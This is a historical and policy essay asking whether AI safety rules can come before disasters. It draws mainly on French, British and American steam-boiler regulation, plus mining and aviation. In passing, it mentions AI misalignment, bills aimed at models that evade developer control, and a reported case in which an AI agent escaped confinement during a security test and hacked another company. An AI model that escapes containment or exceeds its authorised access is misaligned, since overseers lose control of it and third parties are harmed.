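# Can AI safety requirements be written before the accidents?

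## The question and the three ways safety requirements have come about

People in aviation, mining and other dangerous trades often say that safety rules are "written in blood", meaning that people die before anyone writes the rule that might have saved them. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* describes the aviation version, a "tombstone mentality" in which the bodies usually come before the rules. The saying matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments and companies are now writing rules against AI disasters that have not happened. If the saying is always true, these rules will have little force until an AI system has done serious harm, but if there are exceptions, it is worth finding out when people have managed to write a rule earlier and whether anyone then obeyed it.

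There is good evidence that safety requirements often follow accidents. In *MINER Act*, Main (2011), then head of the US mine safety agency, paired three American mining laws with the disasters that preceded them. An explosion at the Farmington mine killed 78 miners in 1968, and Congress passed a coal mine safety act in 1969. Two blasts at the Scotia mine killed 26 people in 1976, and a broader act followed in 1977. Three disasters in 2006 killed 19, and the MINER Act became law the same year. In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) add the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911, which led to rules on sprinklers and emergency exits, and the sinking of the Titanic in 1912, which led to rules on lifeboats and ships' radios.

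Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues identified the milestone accidents in civil aviation from 1988 to 2003, traced the changes in policy, regulation and technology that followed, and concluded that the changes were reactive. This finding deserves less weight than it seems to, because a study that starts from accidents cannot find rules that no accident prompted.

The saying implies both that deaths are necessary for a rule and that they are enough to produce one, but each claim has exceptions.

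### The basic terms, with a steam boiler as the example

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. In a steam boiler, the hazard is the pressurized steam inside the metal shell. It is present as soon as the water boils, and an engineer can identify it before anything bursts. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as the shell splitting at night and releasing steam into an empty building. If the shell splits at noon and kills the stoker, that is an *accident*.

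A *safety requirement* is a stated condition that a product, a process or its maker must meet in order to limit harm. It may come from a law, a standard, an insurer or a company. For the boiler it might be that the shell must withstand its working pressure with a wide margin. This leaves open how thick the plate has to be. A *technical standard* answers questions of that sort: it is a published document, usually the work of a committee of experts, that lays down in detail how to meet the requirement. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, quotes a very early specification of this kind, from a French official circular of 1828:

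t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness of the boiler, d its diameter and n its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. The term n − 1 is the pressure inside minus the one atmosphere outside. A wider boiler or a higher pressure requires thicker plate, and the constant at the end is the least thickness allowed for any boiler.

*Conformity assessment* is the inspection, test or audit that shows whether a requirement is met. French mining engineers, for example, had to check each boiler, stamp its safety devices and return every year.

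Writers on AI use some of these words differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an "AI incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. An engineer would call many such events near misses, and would use "hazard" for whatever made them possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, and notes that there was no consensus definition of "incident" as of July 2025. In the chapters below, "hazard" has its engineering meaning.

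*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "accident" only for unintended failures. It separates these from misuse, where a person sets out to do harm, and from misalignment, where an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. The distinction matters more for AI rules than it did for boiler law, because much of what the drafters of AI rules fear is not an accident in this narrow sense.

### Three routes to a requirement

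An *incident-driven* requirement is one that people write or adopt because of an accident that has already happened. The evidence for it comes from the investigation, which can often establish what broke and what would have prevented the accident. The mining laws came about this way. The obvious drawback is that an accident has to happen first. A less obvious one is that the rule may fit the last accident better than the next.

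Safety requirements have also come from insurers. A company that pays for explosions gains from having fewer of them, and it sees the losses of thousands of customers, while a factory owner sees only one boiler. According to Fressoz, British boiler insurers in the nineteenth century concluded that explosions came mainly from wear, and they set premiums by a boiler's size and, above all, its age. An insurer's requirements reach an owner through a contract, often years before that owner has any accident. They still depend on earlier accidents, because an insurer with no claims to study has little basis for setting a price.

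The remaining way is to write an *anticipatory* requirement, which addresses a kind of harm before it has occurred where the rule applies, as the French government did for boilers in 1823. Without an accident record, regulators have to rely on calculation, tests and experience from elsewhere. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether such a rule worked. If no accidents happen, the rule may have prevented them, or the danger may have been smaller than the regulators thought.

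One standard can mix all of these routes, and many do. The MINER Act followed deaths, but much of its content is about preparing for future emergencies. It requires mine operators to keep emergency plans up to date and to provide refuge chambers and stores of breathable air, which would help in disasters quite unlike those of 2006. It also required wireless communication and tracking equipment that coal mines did not yet have. Main had "no doubt" that private companies would not have developed it for coal mines otherwise. Main's agency enforced the act, so one may discount this judgement a little. Even so, the deaths explain why Congress acted in 2006 far better than they explain everything in the act. It is therefore safer to trace the origin of each clause than to assign a whole standard to one route.

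### What "before" can mean

Whether anyone has written a safety requirement "before the accidents" depends on which accidents one has in mind.

In the most demanding sense, "before" means before any such accident has happened anywhere. There are then no casualties to count, so the case for a rule has to rest on an understanding of how the harm would come about. *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations*, an article by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that this can be enough. It points out that geologists had good grounds to expect the 1980 eruption of Mount St. Helens, though the volcano had been quiet for more than a hundred years and they had no statistics on reawakening volcanoes. It also says the FBI had the intelligence it needed to detect the preparations for the attacks of 11 September 2001 months ahead. These examples show that there can be evidence without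 statistics, but they show less about requirements. Foreseeing a harm is not enough to establish what a rule should require, such as how thick a boiler plate should be, and whatever foresight there was of the 2001 attacks did not prevent them.

The word "such" is also somewhat vague. Other closed vessels had burst under pressure before the first steamboat boiler did, and a critic who defines the class broadly enough can find a precedent for almost anything.

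A weaker sense of "before the accidents" is before any accident *in the country that writes the rule*. The clearest case is France, which regulated boilers in 1823 before any had caused an accident there, because the minister responsible had learned of explosions in England and the United States. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, so that authorities in one country can learn from harm in another and prevent a repeat. Learning from accidents abroad may work less well for AI than it did for boilers. Steam engines spread slowly from country to country, whereas a developer can release the same model in most of the world on the same day. After the first accident, other countries may have only a few weeks to act before they have a similar one.

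"Before the accidents" can also mean before an accident *as severe as the one feared*, when only smaller accidents and near misses have happened. Regulators then have some evidence, but they must judge whether small failures are a guide to big ones. People who work on AI safety often call the smaller disasters "warning shots", and some of them expect such events to win the public over. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* describes this hope as the AI safety version of "regulation is written in blood" and rejects it as callous and as mistaken about how support for regulation comes about. Speakers at a 2026 technology summit in Singapore also argued against waiting, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a ‘Chernobyl moment’, experts warn*. Whether warning shots lead to rules is partly a historical question, and the history of aviation is discouraging.

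### Specifying, adopting and enforcing

To *specify* a requirement is to state the condition precisely enough that someone could check it. To *adopt* it is to make it binding by statute, contract or a company's own commitment. To *enforce* it is to find out who fails to comply and penalize them. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents and recommends safety measures, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether to require them. In February 2026, the NTSB described its record on mid-air collisions in testimony to a Senate committee. After a collision in Indiana killed 83 people in 1969, it recommended a collision avoidance system for all civil aircraft. The FAA put one in place two decades later, after Congress ordered it to. In 2008, the NTSB recommended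 cockpit equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The FAA did not require it, and in January 2025 a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB estimated that the equipment would have alerted the helicopter's pilots, who received no alert, 48 seconds before impact. It would have alerted the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before impact instead of 19.5.

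The board is defending its own advice here, and nobody can be certain what the pilots would have done with the extra seconds. The dates are harder to dispute. Investigators had specified the measure about sixteen years before the accident. The board also counts 281 deaths since 2008 in mid-air collisions and cases where aircraft came too close together, which is evidence against the claim that deaths are enough to bring about a safety requirement.

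Part of the reason is how regulators justify rules. Claims Journal (2012) described the FAA's difficulty justifying new rules after 43 months without a fatal airline crash in the United States. Federal cost-benefit analysis at that time valued each life saved at $6.2 million, and even modest rules could cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars. A rule costing $310 million would have to save 50 lives to break even, but there are few lives to save in an industry with no recent deaths. An analyst can still count the deaths from a disaster that has not happened, multiplied by its probability, but that probability can't be taken from the accident record. This problem is worse for the gravest AI risks, because the record is shorter and the feared event is larger.

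Even specifying a safety requirement is difficult for AI. Aviation engineers work to a figure of 10⁻⁹, or no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for AI, and that almost all current AI standards regulate process, meaning how a company should build or govern a system, rather than what the system must demonstrably be able to do. A company can fully comply with a process standard and still sell a system that fails too often. Setting a failure rate, though, requires defining a failure and measuring how often it occurs. That seems feasible for a system that sorts patients in an emergency ward, but much less so for the chance that a chatbot will help someone make a weapon.

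Enforcement can fail long after the other tasks are complete. In 2010, with all three of the mining laws in force, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. Main reports that surprise inspections, in which officials took control of a mine's telephones on arrival, caught operators ignoring the law. For AI, the methods of checking are themselves immature. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They set out four levels of assurance that an audit might give, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the audited company. They judge that the upper two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have an interest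 in more auditing, but admitting what auditors cannot yet do does little to serve that interest.

### What counts as serious harm

In this report, "serious harm" from AI means an event on roughly the scale used in recent American legislation, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to a Politico report quoted in Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, these figures appear in a bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026, with language that mirrors California's AI laws. The dangers the bill lists are biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) also grades harm by severity, from incident to serious incident to disaster.

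AI has already been linked to a good deal of harm below that line. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) lists arrests of innocent people and suicides that AI systems encouraged. A robot killed a worker at a Ford plant in 1979, and according to Schneier and Ottenheimer, official reports had implicated Tesla's Autopilot driving system in more than 40 deaths by September 2023. There have also been near misses. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped confinement during a security test and hacked into another company (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

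Nobody knows the full number of such events. The OECD's monitor collects them from news reports that language models sort. Its documentation puts the number it finds at about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another, and says these are probably only a subset.

AI safety requirements can therefore no longer come before all harm, but they may still come before larger-scale harm, which is "before" in the sense of severity. A severity threshold has a drawback, which the Autopilot figure illustrates. Crashes that kill one or two people at a time never reach 50 in a single event, however many crashes there are, so a law with a per-event threshold will not cover them.

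### The choice of cases

Researchers looking for precedents for AI regulation tend to turn to the same few industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) names nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. This report adds boilers, electrical goods and industrial robots because together they cover all three routes, and enough documents survive to establish who wrote a requirement, on what evidence, who adopted it and who enforced it. It also includes AI laws and company frameworks because they are the subject of the dispute.

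Well-documented cases are a biased sample. A disaster produces an inquiry, testimony and newspaper reports, while a requirement that prevented one may leave only a committee minute, and a proposal that nobody adopted may leave nothing. This biases the record towards rules that followed incidents. Historians' interest in striking exceptions, such as France in 1823, biases it the other way. The proportion of documented cases that followed a given route is therefore weak evidence of how common that route is. A single well-attested case can still refute the claim that safety requirements always follow accidents, and show what else had to be true at the time for a rule to come first.

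## Steam boilers in France and Britain, 1823 to 1902

France regulated high-pressure boilers in 1823, before it had accidents of its own to learn from. Britain had the same machines sooner and in far greater numbers, but did not regulate factory boilers until 1902. Comparing the two countries is the closest thing to a nineteenth-century test of whether an early rule made people safer.

Eighteenth-century steam boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. In the early nineteenth century, Richard Trevithick and other engineers went above 30 pounds, which saved coal but put more strain on boilers than the designs of the time could bear. Many of the new owners did not understand their equipment. Stokers laid bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector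 knew of a twelve-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. British records show two explosions between 1800 and 1809, and twelve in the next decade, which killed 52 people.

High-pressure engines and gas lighting both reached France from Britain around 1815. A gasworks heated coal to drive off gas and stored the gas in a gasometer, a large metal bell that floated in a tank of water. If the bell leaked, the gas could mix with air and explode.

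### The quarrel in Paris

In March 1822, after Paris newspapers had reported explosions in Britain and the United States, the interior minister, Corbière, banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any dwelling. Fressoz (2014) points out in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* that this amounted to banning them from cities. The Paris health council, which usually sided with industry, refused to apply the ban. The council argued that a stoker could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by putting more weight on the valve, so the ban threatened every steam engine in the city. High-pressure engines also did two or three times as much work with the same amount of coal, and so made less smoke.

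The council then tried accepting an owner's promise to keep the pressure below two atmospheres. The prefect of police rejected this because nobody could watch the stoker all day, and insisted that the machine itself had to be built to be safe. Corbière withdrew the ban and consulted the Academy of Sciences. In April 1823 a committee that included Laplace and Ampère proposed safety devices, and a royal ordinance made them compulsory in October.

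The dispute over gas was more bitter. In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built a gasometer near the grands boulevards that was ten times the size of the largest in London. A British engineer told a House of Commons inquiry that it must be "virtually ungovernable". Baron Walckenaer, who led the neighbours' opposition, conceded that an explosion was improbable, but argued that the consequences would be too terrible to accept any uncertainty. In September 1823 the Conseil d'État, which ruled on administrative disputes, cancelled Pauwels's permit, and the government asked the Academy for another report.

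By then gas companies had committed six million francs. Two academicians, Héron de Villefosse and Thénard, suggested leaving Pauwels's works alone and keeping all later ones out of cities. Their colleagues objected that this would give Pauwels a privilege and put one industry under two laws. Nobody considered demolition, so the academicians wrote the standard to fit his existing gasometer. The rules of 1824 required guide rods to stop the gasometer's bell from swinging, a second suspension chain and a fireproof roof. They set no limit on size and allowed gasworks among houses in every town in France.

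Officials also shortened the Academy's list by removing precautions that needed constant supervision, such as looking for leaks with soapy water. They kept the fittings that an inspector could confirm on a single visit. This was reasonable in one way, since a requirement that nobody can check has little force, but it left much of the daily running of a gasworks to its owner.

Fressoz argues that the standard served to protect industrial capital as much as to limit the danger. The gasometer case supports this reading well. The neighbours got a safer gasometer than they would otherwise have had, but they lost the argument about whether it should be there. Because the standard was national, it also settled the argument against people in other cities before they had raised it.

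Neither machine had caused an accident in France when the government stepped in, and the government acted largely on accidents and proposals from abroad. The health council had reports of seven explosions in Britain between 1815 and 1820 that killed 42 people. Castelbajac, the official in charge of the gas question, had read the evidence that British engineers gave to Parliament and sent it to the academicians, who copied many of the precautions in it. The idea of a safety valve out of the stoker's reach came from a British parliamentary committee of 1817 on steamboats. The French health council had suggested another of the devices, a metal plate that melts when the boiler overheats, in 1819 after the explosion of an autoclave (an ancestor of the pressure cooker).

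### The advantage of having only 200 engines

Britain did not adopt its own committee's proposals in 1817. Fressoz attributes this partly to the number of installations already in use. Britain then had thousands of steam boilers and several dozen gasworks. Applying a new standard to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting the old ones would have given their owners an unfair advantage over anyone who bought a new one. France had only about 200 steam engines and a handful of gasometers at the start of the 1820s, so it could set a standard before most of its machines were installed.

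This argument from a small *installed base*, meaning the machines already in use when someone proposes a requirement, is persuasive, but the Pauwels affair shows a limit to it. France had very few gasometers, but one large one with rich and influential shareholders was enough to determine what the standard would permit. Like the British, the academicians had to choose between retrofitting and exemption, and they gave way even though they had only a few machines to deal with. The money and influence behind the existing machines may matter more than their number.

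When a technology is new, few units are in use, but few accidents have happened either. Britain had few high-pressure boilers in 1805, but nobody could then have cited a record of explosions to justify regulating them. France avoided this problem because it industrialised late, so the French could read about British deaths while they still had only 200 engines. With AI, a country may be in that position only for particular uses that it takes up years after others do.

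France had other advantages. The Revolution had abolished the trade guilds, so no body of masters claimed the right to define good practice. The state also had a corps of mining engineers who could inspect boilers. The British committee of 1817 recommended inspecting the boilers of passenger steamships, but Bartrip reports that nothing came of this because Britain had no official engineers to do the work.

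### Two valves, two plates and a pressure test

The *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* of 29 October 1823 covered every engine that worked above two atmospheres. The owner needed a permit and had to declare the working pressure. Before a maker could sell a boiler, a state engineer had to see it withstand five times its working pressure in a hydraulic press test and stamp it with the pressure it could carry in use. The test used water instead of steam. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that failed would split without exploding.

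Each boiler had to have two safety valves, each large enough to release the excess steam on its own. The stoker could use one, while the other was under a locked grille and the head of the business kept the key.

The ordinance also required two *fusible plates*, discs of lead, tin and bismuth alloy set into the top of the boiler. Steam gets hotter as its pressure rises, so a disc that melts at a chosen temperature also limits the pressure. The smaller plate had to melt at 10 degrees Celsius above the temperature that matched the stamped pressure, and the larger one, under the same locked grille, at 20 degrees above. If the valves stuck or someone weighed them down, a plate would melt and let the steam out. The designers did not want this to depend on workers' decisions, because they assumed that workers caused most accidents.

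They also included precautions in case the devices failed. A boiler room had to have at least 27 times the volume of the boiler, and wide windows on at least two sides, in light frames that opened outwards. A wall at least a metre thick had to separate it from the neighbours, and nobody could live or work above it. State engineers visited every year and had to call for the removal of boilers that age or damage had made dangerous. An owner who broke the rules risked closure.

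The government adopted these requirements before it knew how to apply some of them. Setting the melting point of a fusible plate requires knowing the temperature of steam at each pressure, and the government had to ask the Academy to establish this for pressures of up to 24 atmospheres. The academicians ran a glass tube 20 metres up the tower of a Paris school to measure it. The *Circulaire, du 19 mai 1825, à MM. les Préfets des départemens* explained to local officials that the detailed instruction on pressure tests and fusible plates had been waiting for answers to "very serious" scientific questions. The instruction went out almost nineteen months after the ordinance, as the *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*.

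### The formula of 1828

The rule on thickness came later still. Becquey (1828), in *Troisième instruction relative à l'exécution des ordonnances du Roi*, set out the formula t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3, with the inside diameter d in centimetres, the thickness t in millimetres and the stamped pressure n in atmospheres. Becquey was the director general of bridges, roads and mines. By this formula, a boiler 1 metre wide that works at 5 atmospheres needs

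t = 0.018 × 100 × (5 − 1) + 3 = 7.2 + 3 = 10.2 mm

and the official table gives the same figure. The 7.2 mm is there to hold the pressure. The remaining 3 mm gives the shell some body and makes up for the strength that iron loses through bending, heat and wear. (It was not in itself a legal minimum, which for high-pressure boilers was about 4.5 mm.) Engineers also had to respect a maximum of 14 mm, because very thick plates deteriorated in the fire. Together with the formula, this limited the size of a boiler: at 8 atmospheres it could be no more than 87.3 cm wide.

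Fressoz puts the margin of safety at ten times the working pressure, based on a test at five times that pressure and a plate able to bear twice the test. The margin in the instruction is nine. In May 1828 the king had cut the test for boilers of sheet iron or copper from five times the working pressure to three, since the plates in use were generally too thin for the harsher test. Becquey wanted the plates to be able to bear three times the test pressure, or nine times the working pressure, because a test too close to the breaking point could weaken the metal without visibly damaging it.

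The coefficient 0.018 also fits a safety margin of nine better than one of ten. The stress in the wall of a cylinder under pressure equals the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness. If 0.018 includes a margin of nine, the engineers must have assumed that sheet iron breaks at exactly 2,500 atmospheres. A margin of ten would imply 2,778, which is an unusual figure to choose. The extra 3 mm raised the margin to almost 13 for the new boiler in the example, so "ten" is a fair description of the overall margin.

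British engineers recommended a safety factor of five in the 1850s and considered the extra iron in French boilers wasteful. They thought safety depended more on the quality of the metal than on its thickness. The French authorities knew that quality mattered, and Becquey observed that it varied even within a single sheet. But they refused to rely on the grades under which merchants sold iron, so they asked for metal thick enough to make up for bad sheets, and an inspector can measure thickness far more easily than quality.

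### Wear and blame

Fressoz criticises the French approach for building safety into new boilers and neglecting their upkeep, but the official texts did address upkeep. The ordinance of 1823 required engineers to have worn boilers removed, and Becquey recognised in his instruction that the only way to establish an old boiler's condition was to test it in the press again. The weakness was in the engineers' inspections. They came once a year, mostly checked that the required devices were present, and examined only the outside of the boiler, where internal corrosion does not show.

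The devices were also often missing. In 1827 the mining engineer for Haut-Rhin, in Alsace, found fusible plates on only 4 of the department's 20 boilers. The Société industrielle de Mulhouse, an influential association of manufacturers in the region, refused to apply the rules strictly because it considered them dangerous. It pointed out that nobody could check whether a valve under lock and key was sticking. Officials answered that the owner, who held the key, should check it every day, but the devices were meant to make such daily care unnecessary. Breaches of the rules were so common that judges would not convict on a breach alone.

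In 1830 a manual from the École centrale, an engineering school, also complained that complying with the regulations protected owners in court, even though most accidents came from bad maintenance. Fressoz goes further, arguing that when a machine had an official stamp, the worker became the natural suspect. French mining engineers attributed about a third of explosions to workers' mistakes, whereas mid-century British inspection bodies attributed only a tenth.

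Both figures come from people with an interest in the result. A French engineer who blamed the boiler was also admitting that his own inspection had failed. British insurers sold their policies to owners who feared liability, so it suited them to hold owners responsible. But the French engineers traced the other two thirds of explosions to faults in construction or maintenance, for which the owner had to answer, so compliance did not shield owners completely, though it may have shielded them in part.

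### The British objections

In 1817, British manufacturers urged Parliament to reject a boiler standard. They regarded inspection as an invasion of private property and argued that engineers knew far more about boilers than scientists did. Even the Fellows of the Royal Society whom Parliament consulted admitted to having little practical knowledge. The manufacturers' other arguments concerned obsolescence and self-interest.

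The manufacturers argued that engineering was changing so fast that a fixed design would soon be out of date and might then block a safer one. Fressoz gives an example of how a rule could do harm. In 1820 the City of London stopped a gas company from emptying liquid waste into the Thames. The company switched to a dry purifying process, which protected the fish but left customers with dirtier and more dangerous gas. In France the thickness formula did eventually become a burden, because boiler makers saw no point in using better metal if they could not make the plates thinner. But that complaint did not prevail until the 1860s, so the formula was not out of date from the start.

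The accident record counts heavily against the argument from self-interest, which held that owners already had every reason to prevent explosions because an explosion would destroy their capital and reputation. Bartrip reports 13 recorded explosions in Britain in the 1820s, 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s. Some of the increase reflects better records and more boilers, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines.

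The likely explanation is that owners did not bear most of the cost. An injured worker had to prove that the employer was personally at fault, which was seldom possible in a large firm. Coroners' juries almost always ruled deaths accidental. A boiler maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt".

### Inspection by subscription and by insurance

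In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn persuaded manufacturers in Manchester to form what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and inspectors examined the boilers and advised on repairs and on saving coal. Fairbairn said openly that the association was also meant to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association would not offer insurance because its committee believed that a guaranteed payout would make owners careless.

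The association attracted few members. Fairbairn invited 635 steam users, and 271 had joined when it formally began work in January 1855. In the 1860s it still had fewer than 2,000 boilers enrolled. Many owners wanted insurance as well as advice. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found a boiler insurance company, which insured more than 10,000 boilers by 1865. Rival companies followed, and in 1864 the association gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

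The insurers' requirements differed from the French ones in almost every respect. The insurers set no official thickness and charged mainly by a boiler's age. They promised up to five visits a year, including one inside the boiler, and their engineers recorded the progress of corrosion and proposed repairs. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872), by Marten, chief engineer of the Midland Steam Boiler Inspection and Assurance Company, contains short accounts of the explosions on which the company had gathered information.

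One company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it. Fressoz takes this as proof that insurers aimed to eliminate the risk and not merely to pay for it. The prices can also be read in a way less flattering to insurers. Bartrip found that owners often insured for a token sum, perhaps £100, to get the inspection. If 7 in every 10,000 uninspected boilers exploded each year, claims on a £100 policy would cost the insurer an average of about 1.4 shillings a year. No insurer would spend 17 shillings to save that amount, so inspection made sense because the customer paid for it, and insurers with so little at stake sometimes did not inspect.

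The insurers could not compel anyone either. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company admitted that it could only refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler, and that some boilers it had rejected stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Many owners did not want to stop production for an internal examination. The company then had to either drop the customer or inspect only the outside of the boiler, as French inspectors did.

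The greatest weakness was that inspection covered too few boilers. In 1870 the chief engineer of the same company estimated that fewer than 20,000 British boilers were under independent inspection, less than a fifth of the total. By the 1880s insurers covered about half of the roughly 100,000 boilers in the country, and the rest still had no inspector.

### Which boilers were safer?

According to Fressoz's figures, about 6 in 10,000 boilers exploded each year in France in the 1860s, and about the same in Britain. The rate for British boilers inspected by insurers was about 2 in 10,000. If a fifth of British boilers were in that group, the rest must have exploded at a rate of about 7 in 10,000, slightly above the French average.

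The French standard appears to have been no more effective than British neglect, while the insurers appear to have cut explosions by two thirds or more, but both conclusions are uncertain. Britain, unlike France, did not count its boilers, so its explosion rate depends on estimates. Fressoz relies on insurers' estimates of 80,000 to 90,000 boilers in the 1860s, but witnesses before the parliamentary committee of 1870 gave totals of 100,000 to 200,000. With those totals, Bartrip's figure of 483 explosions over the decade gives a British rate of 2.4 to 4.8 per 10,000 boilers a year, which is lower than the French rate.

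The low rate among insured boilers is also partly due to who bought insurance. Witnesses told the committee that careful firms were the ones that paid for inspection, and that their boilers would have been in good order anyway. Insurers also turned away bad boilers, which lowered the rate further. Inspection therefore accounts for at most the gap between 2 and 7, and probably for less.

The national total of explosions fell from 66 in 1870 to 38 in 1885, while the number of boilers grew. If inspection had only sorted good owners from bad, its spread would not have caused this fall. Fressoz credits the insurers. Bartrip finds the fall hard to explain and lists several other possible causes, including better riveting, an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries, and mild steel, which began to replace wrought iron in 1865.

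The explosion rate may not have fallen permanently. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister James Bryce estimated in June 1895 that one boiler in 2,000 exploded each year, the same proportion as in 1871. This is also weak evidence, because Bryce said he had no certain figure for the number of boilers, and officials were by then recording explosions in more kinds of boiler. International figures for 1882 to 1892 show almost the same rate in France and Britain, just under 5 explosions per 10,000 boilers.

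It is even harder to say whether the French standard worked in its strictest years. The mining administration recorded 58 boiler explosions between 1827 and 1848, and French industry had about 3,000 steam engines in 1838. That is roughly 9 explosions a year per 10,000 engines. The figure is crude because some engines had more than one boiler, but it does not suggest that the period was unusually safe. Since so many owners ignored the rules, a poor result would reflect enforcement as much as the rules themselves.

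France has a better claim to success with gas than with boilers. An inquiry around 1820 found British companies storing gas in huge sacks and old beer barrels, twenty years after the industry began there. The first Paris gasworks were much better built. In 1865 a gasometer in London exploded and killed 12 people, and London did not get a board to oversee its gasworks until 1872. This comparison looks at the quality of the equipment and doesn't count accidents in both countries, so it supports the French standard without proving that it saved lives.

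### How private inspection delayed the law

Bartrip judges the private inspectors more harshly than Fressoz does. They had good safety records with the boilers they examined, but inspection was voluntary, so it was "never effective in controlling explosions" across the country. It almost certainly also delayed government action. When members of Parliament introduced a bill for compulsory inspection in 1869, the inspection and insurance companies opposed it, and one sent its directors to London to lobby. The sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate.

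Parliament then appointed a committee whose chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. In 1871 it advised against compulsory inspection. It thought explosions, especially those that inspection could prevent, were too rare to justify it, and feared that owners would feel less responsible if the state checked their boilers. It preferred to make owners prove that an explosion was not their fault. This was a serious alternative to inspection, but the bill to enact it also failed.

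Bartrip's figures add up to 1,565 recorded deaths from boiler explosions between 1800 and 1869, and the catalogue entry for the registers of the Manchester Steam Users' Association gives 617 dead and 997 injured between 1864 and 1874. After another series of explosions, including one at Batley that killed 16 people, Parliament passed the Boiler Explosions Act in 1882. It required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, to investigate them, but it did not require anyone to inspect a boiler. For most of the century, then, steady deaths did not lead to a safety requirement, partly because a voluntary scheme allowed politicians to believe that someone was already dealing with the problem.

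### Cost, invention and the retreat of 1865

French manufacturers complained that the boiler rules had held back industry. The standard must have made boilers more expensive, because it required thicker metal. On the French engineers' own assumptions about iron, a boiler with a margin of five would have needed 4 mm of metal to hold the pressure in the example above, instead of 7.2 mm. In 1860, when the government held an inquiry before its free trade agreement with Britain, boiler makers reported that their British rivals could sell for 30 to 40 per cent less. They blamed the price of coal, iron and copper, and the larger workshops and better machine tools of the British, but not the standard. This is fairly good evidence that the standard was not ruining them, because they had every reason to mention it if it was.

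Fressoz also rejects the claim that the standard discouraged invention. Pauwels, whose gasometer had caused the quarrel, later invented several important safety devices, including a regulator that kept the gas in the mains at a steady pressure. After 1850 Julien Belleville developed the water-tube boiler, which heats water in narrow tubes instead of one wide vessel. Under the French formula, wider boilers needed thicker plates, which gave designers a reason to look for something narrower. Belleville advertised his boilers as explosion-proof, and the Royal Navy put them in its cruisers in the 1890s. It is plausible but not certain that the standard encouraged this design, since expensive coal already gave French engineers good reason to look for efficient high-pressure boilers. But the strict rules did not prevent France from producing one of the century's important boiler designs.

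As engines multiplied, the French mining administration left more and more of the inspection to the manufacturers. In January 1865, under pressure from industry, the government abolished both the thickness requirement and the yearly visit by state engineers. It still required a second safety valve and a water-level indicator, which most British boilers had in any case. In the same year the Mulhouse manufacturers founded an inspection association on the Manchester model, and others followed. An 1880 decree made yearly inspection compulsory again, both inside and outside the boiler, but did not specify who should carry it out. At the start of the twentieth century the associations inspected about 30 per cent of France's 100,000 boilers. British owners could still legally refuse to have their boilers inspected at that time.

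## Steam boilers in the United States, 1838 to 1915

American boiler rules fit the saying that safety rules are "written in blood" better than French or British rules do. Congress passed steamboat safety laws in 1838, 1852 and 1871, each after many deaths, and the first detailed state rules for factory boilers followed an explosion that killed 58 people in 1905. But engineers had worked out much of the content of these rules long before, so the disasters mostly explain when Americans adopted them.

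### The experiments of the Franklin Institute

The first major explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816, and for years nobody was sure why boilers burst. Some people blamed careless crews, while others thought the water inside broke down into hydrogen and oxygen. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that taught science to working men, set out to test such theories (Mashaw 2008). The federal government contributed $1,500.

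The Institute's report of 1836 disproved several of the theories and showed that a boiler could explode violently without any sudden rise in pressure. It came with a draft law of twenty sections. The draft required inspectors to test each boiler with water at three times its normal working pressure, and it allowed makers to use only certain metals, in plates of a minimum thickness.

Congress therefore had more information than the French government did in 1823. It had experimental results, English translations of the French ordinances (printed in the Institute's journal) and a long record of American deaths, including 273 reported between 1825 and 1830. President Jackson had asked for a law in 1833, but Congress did not act on the Institute's proposal.

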